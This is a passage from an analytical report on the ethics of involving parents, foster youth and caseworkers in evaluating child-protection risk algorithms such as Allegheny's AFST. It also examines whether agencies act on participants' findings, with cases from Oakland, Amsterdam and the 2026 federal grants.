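A project can't recruit parents with a risk score by advertising if few of them know that the agency uses algorithms, as in New York. Only the agency knows which families have a score. If the agency sends the invitations, parents will wonder who reads their replies. It could give researchers the list instead, but it would then be sharing confidential information without asking the families.

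Researchers can recruit families without a list of who has been scored by inviting anyone who has dealt with an agency. Stapleton and colleagues did this in 2022 and explained predictive models at the start of each workshop. Recruiting this way protected families' privacy, but the researchers couldn't tell which participants had ever had a risk score.

Explaining the tool can also upset people. Kassy, the New York student whose call for help led to an investigation, first heard about the algorithms when Washington interviewed her. She said agency staff "know how to make a human feel inhumane". An interviewer who tells a parent about the tool should be ready to explain what the parent can do about it, which may be very little.

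Caseworkers have a milder version of the same problem. Kawakami and colleagues report that a screener at the Allegheny hotline asked an interviewer how the AFST worked, hoping to settle some longstanding questions. An explanation would have been a fair return for the screener's time, but it would also have affected the guesswork the researchers had come to study, and the county didn't want staff to know much about the model.

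### Getting the agency's permission

Researchers need an agency's consent to watch its caseworkers, and often to see records or find out how the model works. Kawakami and colleagues write that public agencies rarely open their doors, and they credit Allegheny County for doing so. They worked with the county as outside researchers but did the analysis and writing independently. This is a good safeguard against interference, though they also hoped to continue the collaboration, and researchers who want to come back have a reason to be tactful. (Their paper is still fairly blunt about the pressure on staff to follow scores.)

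Stapleton and colleagues had more freedom because they worked without an agency, but they couldn't watch a screener work or check a parent's account against her file. Washington and the researchers who drew the housing comics partly made up for this lack of access by using public documents, but these rarely show how a supervisor reacts when someone disagrees with a score.

### What parents can safely say

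Many parents who have been through an investigation are careful about what they tell professionals. One New York mother told Washington that a therapist she trusted had reported her, citing her polyamorous relationship as a concern. Another withdrew her consent to share medical information, but her provider kept sharing it.

In *Changing Narratives* (Evans, 2026), English parents described similar fears. Some were reluctant to challenge services because they might be blamed more or lose their children. Questions about mental health could feel like a trick, because a parent who seemed well might get less help and one who seemed very unwell might lose a child. Parents may be equally guarded when researchers ask such questions.

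Stapleton and colleagues took sensible precautions by consulting parents about the study's design and running parents-only workshops with a parents' organisation. Parents in those workshops couldn't question a caseworker directly, though a shared document of comments partly made up for this.

A promise of confidentiality also has legal limits, because the law may require a researcher to report suspected abuse. The rules depend on where the research takes place, who the researcher is, and whether the project involves children.

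The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates a duty in England to report child sexual abuse. According to the children's charity NSPCC (2026), the duty applies to people in "regulated activity" with children, such as teachers, social workers and healthcare staff. It is not yet in force, and a minister said it would start no earlier than 12 months after the Act became law (Parallel Parliament, *Offences against Children*, 2026).

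The threshold for reporting is fairly low. The 2025 bill, quoted in Mandate Now's *Comparison between the amendments introduced by the Conservative government* (2025), required adults to report if they were "given reason to suspect" a child sex offence. The duty doesn't cover neglect or physical abuse, but the Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) notes that adults in regulated activity already have to follow statutory guidance on safeguarding children. A researcher who interviews only parents would probably not be in regulated activity, though a university ethics committee may still require them to break confidentiality if a child is in serious danger.

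Pennsylvania's Child Protective Services Law covers more kinds of abuse. Its mandated reporters include licensed health professionals and school or university employees who have direct contact with children. They must report if, for example, someone tells them directly that an identifiable child has been abused. A computer scientist who meets only parents may not be a mandated reporter, but a psychologist on the same team probably is. New Jersey requires everyone to report. An online workshop with people from several states may therefore raise questions under several laws. A federal Certificate of Confidentiality can help US researchers resist a subpoena for interview records, but it doesn't remove a state duty to report.

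Researchers should explain these limits before anyone speaks, although the parents with the most serious stories may then say the least. Asking about an invented family, as in the housing comics and failure cards, reduces the risk that someone will accidentally reveal something reportable, but it produces weaker evidence than a parent's account of her own case.

### Doubts about the researchers

Participants have to decide whose side the researchers are on. One attorney suspected that the models' inventors were running the 2022 workshops, and thought they wanted to sell their tools, become prominent in their fields, or both. A parent advocate asked, "What is the point of all this data-driven focus mess?" She pressed the lead researcher on whether the work could help families or would just get him a publication and advance his career.

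The researchers thought these suspicions seemed justified, because most earlier computing research on child protection had helped develop tools for assessing families or had partnered with agencies. It would be best to tell participants at the start about connections such as Chouldechova's earlier work with the AFST's developers, even if some then leave.

Participants also have good reason to ask what will happen to their answers. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that a challenge affected families raised in earlier research did not appear in any official document about the AFST, even as a rejected suggestion.

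Anonymity protects participants but leaves the researchers with the credit, as Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge. A good solution is to let participants choose whether to be named. *Living Assessments*, the National Children's Bureau's summary of a five-year English project, reports that three parents contributed substantially to a journal article and two of them agreed to be named as authors.

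### Caseworkers' jobs and time

Caseworkers may worry that their managers will retaliate if they criticise a tool. Stapleton and colleagues cited possible retaliation against workers as a reason for quoting participants anonymously. But they also published one table of participants' jobs and another of their ethnicity, gender, age and education, with the same code numbers in both. A colleague might recognise someone by combining the tables, although this was less likely because participants came from several states.

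Kawakami and colleagues studied a single office, so they needed stricter rules and published staff demographics only as totals. Only one of the nine screeners had been in the job for less than a year, so labelling a quotation with length of service could have identified that person to everyone at the hotline. But without those labels, readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a new or an experienced screener, which matters because new staff are the most likely to follow the score.

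Reporting results only as totals doesn't stop colleagues from finding out who took part. One screener said staff sat so close together that "I hear everything", so colleagues would probably notice who was talking to a researcher. Interviews away from the office would be more private, but staff would have to use their own time unless the agency released them from work.

The Allegheny study took place during working hours, and some staff couldn't finish it. Two of the four supervisors gave interviews but weren't observed. Three screeners answered only the first set of interview questions, so they weren't asked about topics the researchers added after their first visit. The researchers were right not to disrupt a child-abuse hotline, but the busiest staff may have had the least chance to describe how they use a score when they are busy.

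### Retelling a removal

Research can require people to describe the worst event of their lives to a stranger. Evans reports that parents already had to repeat the same stories to services. One parent said their daughter was so frightened of the family support worker that she wanted to hide when she saw them in a local shop.

Stapleton and colleagues asked participants whether an agency had ever investigated them, but not whether it had removed a child. They worried that a direct question might pressure someone into reliving a traumatic experience. Participants could still bring up their own histories, and several did.

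This choice was kind, but it left the researchers without some useful evidence. They can't say whether parents who had lost a child viewed the models differently from parents who had only been investigated. They also didn't ask whether participants had been in foster care or adopted, so there may have been more than the one former foster youth and one adoptee they report. A private, optional question after the workshop might have recovered some of this information.

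### Payment and benefits

Paying people makes it easier for those on low incomes to take part, and is also a way to recognise their work. The 2022 workshops paid $50 for a 90-minute discussion and two short surveys, roughly $27 to $30 an hour. Aberystwyth University's *LEAP payment policy* sets rates of £25 an hour for some tasks and £150 for a workshop of up to half a day, including reasonable preparation.

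A fee for taking part may affect a participant's benefits. In England, Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, falls by 55p for each pound of earnings above any work allowance. If a £150 fee counted as earnings, it could reduce someone's benefit by up to £82.50. American programmes have their own rules, and some differ between states. A parent who doesn't report a fee could also have to explain why to an agency she already fears.

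Researchers could pay for independent benefits advice and let people choose a smaller fee or spread the payment over several months, but the poorest participants may then end up with the least money. In the Living Assessments project, the National Children's Bureau (NCB) paid members for both their time and their expenses (Berry and Duschinsky, *Changing Narratives*). Someone who turned down the fee to protect their benefits would still have their expenses covered.

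### Children and teenagers

The 2022 workshops excluded anyone under 18. This avoids difficult questions about consent, since the agency that removed a child may also help decide whether the child can take part in research. But it also leaves out the children these tools are supposed to protect.

Children in care can contribute if researchers plan for it. *You've come to children that are in care* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes a group in north-east England that advised on a trial of a health service. The group met nine times for about an hour. Alderson, Brown and colleagues interviewed seven children in care and care leavers about the experience, as well as the researchers and an officer from a Children in Care Council. Young people who join a group like this are probably more confident with adults than most children in care, so their views may not be typical.

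The National Children's Bureau pays travel costs for a trusted person to accompany a young member of its social care group. This makes it easier for a nervous teenager to come, but it costs more, and a teenager may be less frank about a foster home if the trusted person is the foster carer.

Involving children can also change researchers' legal position. In England, people who work with children under supervision lost their exemption from the definition of regulated activity on 1 September 2026, according to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *Change to the definition of regulated activity with children* (2026). A research assistant who helps run regular sessions may now fall within the definition, depending on the work and how often they do it. If so, the new reporting duty could apply to them once it starts.

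Other researchers work with adults who represent children. *A System of Care, Not Control* (2026) describes work with guardians ad litem, who represent children's interests in court, to design ways of keeping young people in care safe online. This spares children from taking part, but a guardian may not know everything a child has experienced and may disagree with the child about what was harmful.

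### Five years of Living Assessments

In most of the studies of risk tools, researchers met participants once or twice. Living Assessments shows what is needed to keep parents and young people involved for years. The project was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, and ran from 2020 to 2025. It studied social care assessments in England, not algorithms, but the assessments raise many of the same fears.

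The pandemic delayed recruitment until the second year, when NCB's groups of parents, disabled young people and care leavers started with 25 members in total. Some members later left and NCB recruited others, and about 20 were active in 2023. Each group had its own lead facilitator, and NCB's research, policy and participation staff helped, as did research assistants on placement.

Together, the groups held 12 to 14 online meetings a year, or about four each. In 2024 the meetings lasted from 90 minutes to three hours. Over the whole project, the care leavers' group held seventeen 90-minute discussions, so a member who attended all of them gave about 25 hours, not counting events and other activities. Members helped plan the work, and some sessions covered research methods, such as how to review existing studies. People who understand how a study works can criticise its questions as well as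 answer them, but learning this takes longer than a single workshop.

NCB also had to find a way to keep the groups going after the project ended. In its summary, it expected them to have a full schedule of funded activities for the year from April 2025. A university team with a two-year grant would find this difficult. If the group closes when the grant ends, its members lose their chance to find out whether anything changed.

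Berry and Duschinsky call the approach "a model that works", but both worked on the project, and they accept that the approach doesn't guarantee influence. Members were less satisfied with the results. In *Changing Narratives* (Singhvi and Colahan, 2026), many care leavers described a cycle in which people asked for their views and then did little. Sustained involvement can give people more skill and confidence, but it also gives them more time to notice when nobody acts on their views.

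### A plan for one modest evaluation

Suppose a US county of about a million people already uses a hotline risk score. An independent funder will pay for an evaluation lasting about six months, the agency will cooperate, and a local parents' organisation wants to help. The evaluation aims to find harms and trace how they happen, not to estimate how common they are. To keep the project small, all participants are at least 18. The prices below are assumptions.

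| Who | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and relatives | 12 | 5 | 60 | $2,400 |
| Former foster youth | 6 | 5 | 30 | $1,200 |
| Caseworkers | 8 | 3 | 24 | $960 |
| Parents who help to lead the study | 2 | 40 | 80 | $3,200 |
| Total | 28 | | 194 | $7,760 |

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers sign an agreement with the agency. The agency must explain in plain language what the score is and the rules for using it, and it can't edit the findings or ask who took part. If the agency refuses, the researchers can interview caseworkers outside work hours and rely on public documents, but they will learn less about the model.

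A lawyer writes a one-page explanation of what the researchers would have to report. A counsellor attends every group session in case someone becomes distressed. The counsellor is probably a mandated reporter, and participants need to know this before they ask for help.

The parents are in two groups of six, one recruited through the parents' organisation and the other through legal aid offices, food banks and libraries. The two groups work separately so that the researchers can compare the harms each finds. The former foster youth form a third group. Each participant has a private half-hour call, attends two two-hour sessions, and spends half an hour checking how the draft report uses their words. The sessions start with the case of an invented family, and anyone who wants to describe their own case can do so privately afterwards.

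At least half of the caseworkers should have been in their jobs for less than two years. Each has a two-hour interview away from the office and an hour to comment on the draft. They do both in paid work time, so the $960 covers their shifts. The final report attaches a description to a quotation only if the description fits at least three of the caseworkers.

The plan also includes $1,440 for childcare and travel, $1,800 for the counsellor, $600 for benefits advice, $1,500 for the lawyer and $5,000 for the parents' organisation's help. With 400 hours of researchers' time at $60 an hour, the total comes to about $42,000. More than half of that pays for the researchers, so a county would save very little by cutting participants' fees.

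An evaluation of this size would still miss a lot. Even if the researchers chose the 12 parents at random, they would have only about a 46 per cent chance of including someone who had experienced a harm that affects one family in 20.

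## Do the findings change what agencies do?

An agency can cooperate with an evaluation, publish the report and change nothing. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena argue that how agencies record participation makes this likely. They read 22 documents about three cases: the AFST, the Detroit police's use of facial recognition, and an Oakland law on buying surveillance technology. They conclude that official records include comments that fit an agency's categories, such as questions about data security, but omit those that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to use a tool at all.

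Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", in which an agency answers for what it has written down but decides what to write down before it meets anyone, when it drafts the contract, the ethics review and the reporting forms. Those forms may have room for a comment on the threshold but none for a refusal. If they are right, better workshops won't help much, because the agency has settled what counts as input before the workshop starts.

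### Six meetings in Allegheny County

Pandey and Saxena coded each document for five things: whose voice appears, what words describe people's contributions, how the agency justifies its decisions, where in the document people's views appear, and what people said elsewhere that the document omits. Their worked example comes from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had sought input through "various meetings, including six project-specific meetings". This sentence is in the county's voice and mentions no families. It appears prominently in the document and gives the number of meetings, but it doesn't include what people wanted.

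That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the county went on to say that it had held three early meetings for "key external stakeholders and funders", then three open ones to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It said feedback from these meetings had influenced the project but gave no example. The minutes might include one. Lipton asked the county for them under Pennsylvania's right-to-know law in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool RFP Responses and Development Materials*.

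Pandey and Saxena also report that the families whose data enter the AFST do not appear as participants in any of the 22 documents. This seems slightly too strong given the county's own process evaluation, which the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates wrote in 2018 and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reprinted in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The evaluation lists "consumer groups" among those the community meetings were for. In human services, consumers are usually the people who use the services, and Pandey and Saxena's list of stakeholders leaves them out. The meetings also discussed whether the tool would preserve or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities, a much more serious objection than data security. Presenters answered that it should ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less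 room for screeners' biases.

A weaker form of the claim holds up. The evaluation doesn't show that any parent the county had investigated came to a meeting, or what such a parent said. After the launch, Hornby Zeller interviewed a dozen people, at most four of whom seem to have come from outside the department, and it listed no parents among them. That is a slim basis for its conclusion that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's openness. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* set this praise beside criticism from Virginia Eubanks, who devoted a chapter of her book *Automating Inequality* to the tool. One interviewee from outside the department said that the county's presentation had not changed in two years. If two years of feedback didn't change it, the meetings were probably for informing people rather than consulting them.

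Pandey and Saxena argue that the county omitted objections, but the dates of their sources weaken that argument. To show an omission, they need evidence that people raised the objections elsewhere. For Allegheny, they rely on the workshops that Brown and colleagues ran in 2018, where families objected to treating poverty as a defect. But five of the eight county documents date from January 2018 or earlier, so they could not have recorded those objections. Their method also requires one document by a community group in each case, and the Allegheny list doesn't appear to contain one. Families may well have made the same complaint before the launch, but these documents can't show that the county heard it and left it out.

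### Whose feedback changed the tool

The county's documents describe feedback from staff that changed the AFST. Version 1 predicted placement and the chance of another report if the hotline closed the first one. The county dropped the second prediction from Version 2. Screeners had found that it often gave high scores to calls that didn't seem to need an investigation, and hospital records showed that it was less closely related to serious abuse than the placement prediction was. The county also noted that reports to the hotline were the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so predicting further reports would flag too many Black children. Because the county had three reasons for the change, it's hard to tell how much the screeners' opinion counted. Their influence is clearer in the addition of the current allegation, which they had asked for.

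The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it removed public-benefit records from Version 2 because the current data no longer matched the older data it had used to build the model. Because parents had also complained about stigma, a researcher who compared their complaints with the new list of variables could easily count the removal as a success for participation.

Staff feedback also had limited effect. In the process evaluation, one employee asked for a clearer explanation of how the tool's "risk" differed from the staff's. That difference still troubled screeners when Kawakami and colleagues interviewed them in 2021. Only eight of 18 screeners said the tool would strengthen their work. In response, Hornby Zeller recommended that the county "increase user buy-in" and suggested a target of 85 per cent of screeners using the tool always or almost always. Hornby Zeller thus treated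 doubts about the tool as a problem with the staff, which supports the idea of a legibility trap better than the six meetings do.

The county has consulted families most directly on Hello Baby, its voluntary early-support model, where they have less to object to than at the hotline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists families who had used prevention services, with a focus on fathers, among the groups that gave feedback. The department wrote that it had incorporated all the input, again without naming a change. According to a programme summary on freshspectrum, a council of Hello Baby parents formed in August 2023 to share experiences and contribute to decisions.

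### How much power participants usually get

Allegheny is not unusual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or thresholds. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, and fewer than a quarter of the projects met with the same people more than once.

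That last result is partly due to how the researchers found the papers. They searched for reports on the design of an AI system, and a project that participants had persuaded the organisers to drop would probably never have produced one. The review also covers education, health care and social media, not only public services. It is still good evidence that people who publish about participation rarely offer the choice that many parents in the 2022 workshops wanted most.

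*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, gives a more favourable picture, but it included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. This excludes much of the weak consultation that Delgado and colleagues counted, and it doesn't show that participants actually influenced any decisions. Of the 131 projects, Mushkani classified 39 as community-led, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. In both surveys, participants seldom helped build the model. Mushkani found participation in model development in nine projects and in model training in 16.

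Delgado and colleagues also found many projects that used stand-ins for the people affected, such as teachers speaking for children. Service providers had a similar role in Allegheny. They know many families, but they may depend on the county for funding, and their clients may not tell them everything.

### Detroit and Oakland

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the technology was racially biased and that mostly White cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena treat this as an example of the legibility trap, but the council heard the objections and rejected them, which is different from leaving them out of its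 records. Their source for the exchange is also a radio station's report, which can't show what those records left out.

Organisers later won an ordinance, passed in 2021, that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology. It has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what those are.

Oakland's law is stronger. The city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre at the port. The commission must review any surveillance technology before the city can acquire it. The council must then consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the plan protects civil liberties. Departments also report every year on the technology they use. Pandey and Saxena attribute the law's partial success to four features: a power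 to refuse that predates any particular consultation, a review body outside the department it reviews, a burden of proof on the city, and annual checks.

The law has failed in practice as well. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the law by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission can do little reviewing without such documents, and its nine volunteer members had no full-time staff to get them from city departments.

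Oakland is also an incomplete model. The commission only advises the council, which has the power to refuse approval, so people who live under surveillance still depend on politicians to take their side. Pandey and Saxena show that the law requires a review before approval, but they don't report how many purchases the commission stopped or changed. The law covers surveillance technology, so a county would have to write a new one to cover a child-protection score built from records it already holds.

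### Tools that agencies dropped

An agency giving up a tool would be the clearest sign that criticism had an effect. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that in 24 cases the organisation had abandoned the algorithm. The researchers chose well-documented cases and had no comparison group of tools that nobody campaigned against, so this figure is not a success rate. They also relied on public sources, and warn that organisations may have had other, unannounced reasons, such as money.

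Most of the campaigns involved several kinds of pressure at once. Arkansas adopted an algorithm that cut the hours of home care many disabled people received through Medicaid. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessments by people. Nobody at the state could explain the cuts. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a state court invalidated it. People who had lost care supplied the evidence of harm, and lawyers and journalists helped them press the case, but the policy changed because of the court ruling, not the letter alone.

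Amsterdam consulted people on benefits before it tried Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the case in 2025. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the project itself, not only to its settings. The city had put unusual effort into testing the model for bias and went ahead with a pilot in 2023. It dropped the model after the pilot, in which Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

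Amsterdam most likely stopped because the pilot's results were poor, since it had gone ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections. Those objections may have made it easier to stop, as may the memory of a national scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. A better-performing model would have tested the council's influence more, because the city would have had to choose between its own results and the council's principles.

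St Paul, Minnesota, is a better example of opposition stopping a project. In 2018 the city, its school district and Ramsey County agreed to share data about children and use predictive analytics to identify those at risk. Parents, teachers and community groups formed a coalition against what they called the "cradle to prison algorithm", and the three governments dissolved the agreement in January 2019. Poor performance can't explain this, because no model was in use. But the opponents succeeded through a political campaign rather than by taking part in workshops, and the governments had less to lose than an agency that has relied on a tool for years.

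Other child-protection agencies dropped tools with no obvious push from families. In 2017, Illinois ended a programme that scored children's risk of death or serious injury, after the agency's director said it had failed to predict the worst cases. Oregon announced in 2022 that it would stop using a hotline tool inspired by the AFST, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. Officials said a different process would help reduce disparities. The timing suggests the press coverage mattered, though the state may already have had doubts. The Associated Press drew on an analysis by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who interviewed Allegheny's screeners, so research with caseworkers may have contributed indirectly. If so, that research had more effect in Oregon than in Allegheny, which kept its tool.

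### Why agencies hold back

Agencies have some good reasons not to hand over decisions. A county can't transfer its legal duty to protect children to a panel of parents, and its officials answer to the public when a child dies. It also has little time to spare. Allegheny's hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017 and had 23 screener positions in 2019, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

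Researchers who try to share power run into similar problems. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on participatory projects. They could often discuss how an agency would use AI but not whether it should. One pointed out that children are affected by child-protection decisions but have no legal power to make them. The same person had to deal with state departments, courts, judges, attorneys and IT contractors, and called it "a very messy world". Academics also had to publish quickly and find new money before a grant ran out. Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of involvement, but argued that this was better than nothing.

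A two-hour session can be better than nothing if participants know what they can change. Delgado and colleagues warn that it can be worse than nothing when it takes people's time for someone else's benefit or replaces a more serious process. An agency that has already signed a contract should tell participants so, and ask them about the threshold or the training rather than imply that they can stop the project.

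### What could give findings force

A veto is the strongest option and the hardest to design. Parents who distrust the agency might use it to block a tool that protects children by keeping the hotline from closing reports about them, and those children would have no vote. As a compromise, a panel of parents, former foster youth and caseworkers could suspend a tool until an independent review was complete. Elected officials would then have to vote in public to restart it. To avoid ending up like Oakland's commission, the panel would need paid staff and a legal right to documents.

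A duty to reply in writing would be less burdensome, and Allegheny County has already published such replies. It commissioned outside ethicists to review the AFST and published a response. It did the same for Hello Baby, publishing its *Response to Independent Reviews* in 2020. When the reviewers suggested examining whether eligibility was fair, the department pointed to its existing analysis and promised further technical reports.

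Parents could have the same right as ethicists. Suppose a panel objects that one sibling's score stands for the whole family. The county would have 90 days to publish the objection in the panel's own words, accept or reject it, and give its evidence. If it accepted the objection, it would also have to say who would make the change and by when. If it rejected the objection, parents could take the reply to a council hearing or a journalist. Pandey and Saxena similarly call for agencies to publish dissent and demands not to deploy a tool. An agency can satisfy such a duty with a perfunctory reply, so an outside body such as a council or funder needs the power to reject bad replies.

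Agencies can also make changes through their contracts, which fix many choices before families hear of a tool. Allegheny County asked for proposals for "decision-support tools and predictive analytics" in 2014 and received 15. In 2015 it decided to use the winning team's work at the hotline. By then, it was already late for a parent to argue that the money should go to families. A county could ask parents before it invites bids and write their conditions into the contract. For example, the supplier might have to disclose every variable, correct faults by a deadline and accept cancellation without a penalty if the tool failed a trial. British councils described depending on vendors to make changes, and these terms would also help with that problem.

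The county's budget suggests how little participation would add to the price. By its own figures from 2019, the first AFST cost $1,185,424: $500,000 for the university team that designed it, $280,000 for technology and about $405,000 for two outside evaluations. The list has no item for paying families to take part. One per cent of the total would have bought almost 300 hours of their time at $40 an hour. (Stapleton and colleagues' figure of more than $1 million for the developers looks closer to this total than to the designers' share.)

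Agencies can also debate whether to adopt a system while it is still a proposal. The Situate AI Guidebook (Kawakami et al., 2024), which Mushkani describes as a toolkit for early deliberation about proposed public-sector systems, gives agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates questions to work through together. The questions cover the goals of the proposed system, social and legal concerns, the data and model, and how the agency would govern it. Rejecting a system is much easier at this stage than after launch. But using the guidebook is voluntary, and an agency can discuss every question and still go ahead with the system.

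### What the 2026 federal grants require

The US government now has a chance to attach its own conditions. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered grants to state, territorial and tribal child-protection agencies (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). ACF argues that predictive tools can steer low-risk families away from the system and draw attention faster to children in danger, and that counties have already tested promising uses. By August it had chosen ten recipients: the District of Columbia, Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026).

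In its rules for *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families expects agencies to engage "families and community stakeholders in design and oversight". This goes further than Allegheny's early meetings did, but the rules don't specify a number of families, give them a veto or require an agency to answer them. An agency could probably meet the expectation with a few well-documented meetings.

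Engagement also counts for little in the scoring. Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including bonuses. Three of the items they assessed deal directly with community trust, engagement or experience with engagement, and each appears under a broader heading that has seven to twelve items. The notice doesn't list points for individual items, but if all the items under a heading counted equally, these three would be worth about nine points together. An agency could earn ten points by joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, a federal initiative on foster homes.

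Two other conditions could limit what families can change. Recipients must design, implement and test predictive analytics, so an agency can't let families reject the idea and still fulfil the grant's purpose. The notice also bars spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, to the extent the law permits. Reviewers give credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations", but a cautious agency might still avoid paying for a study of whether its score treats Black families unfairly.

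The Administration for Children and Families can ask for more because the projects are cooperative agreements, under which federal staff review and approve each project's plans before the recipient puts them into practice. Staff could ask what families objected to and what the recipient did about it, though the notice doesn't commit them to asking. The projects were due to start on September 30, 2026, so it is too early to know how the ten recipients will treat families' views.

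Applicants for the first round had less than seven weeks between the announcement and the deadline, which is very little time to recruit parents, explain a model and change a proposal. The notice also lists deadlines in June 2027 and June 2028, so an agency considering those later rounds has time to ask families before it decides whether to apply.
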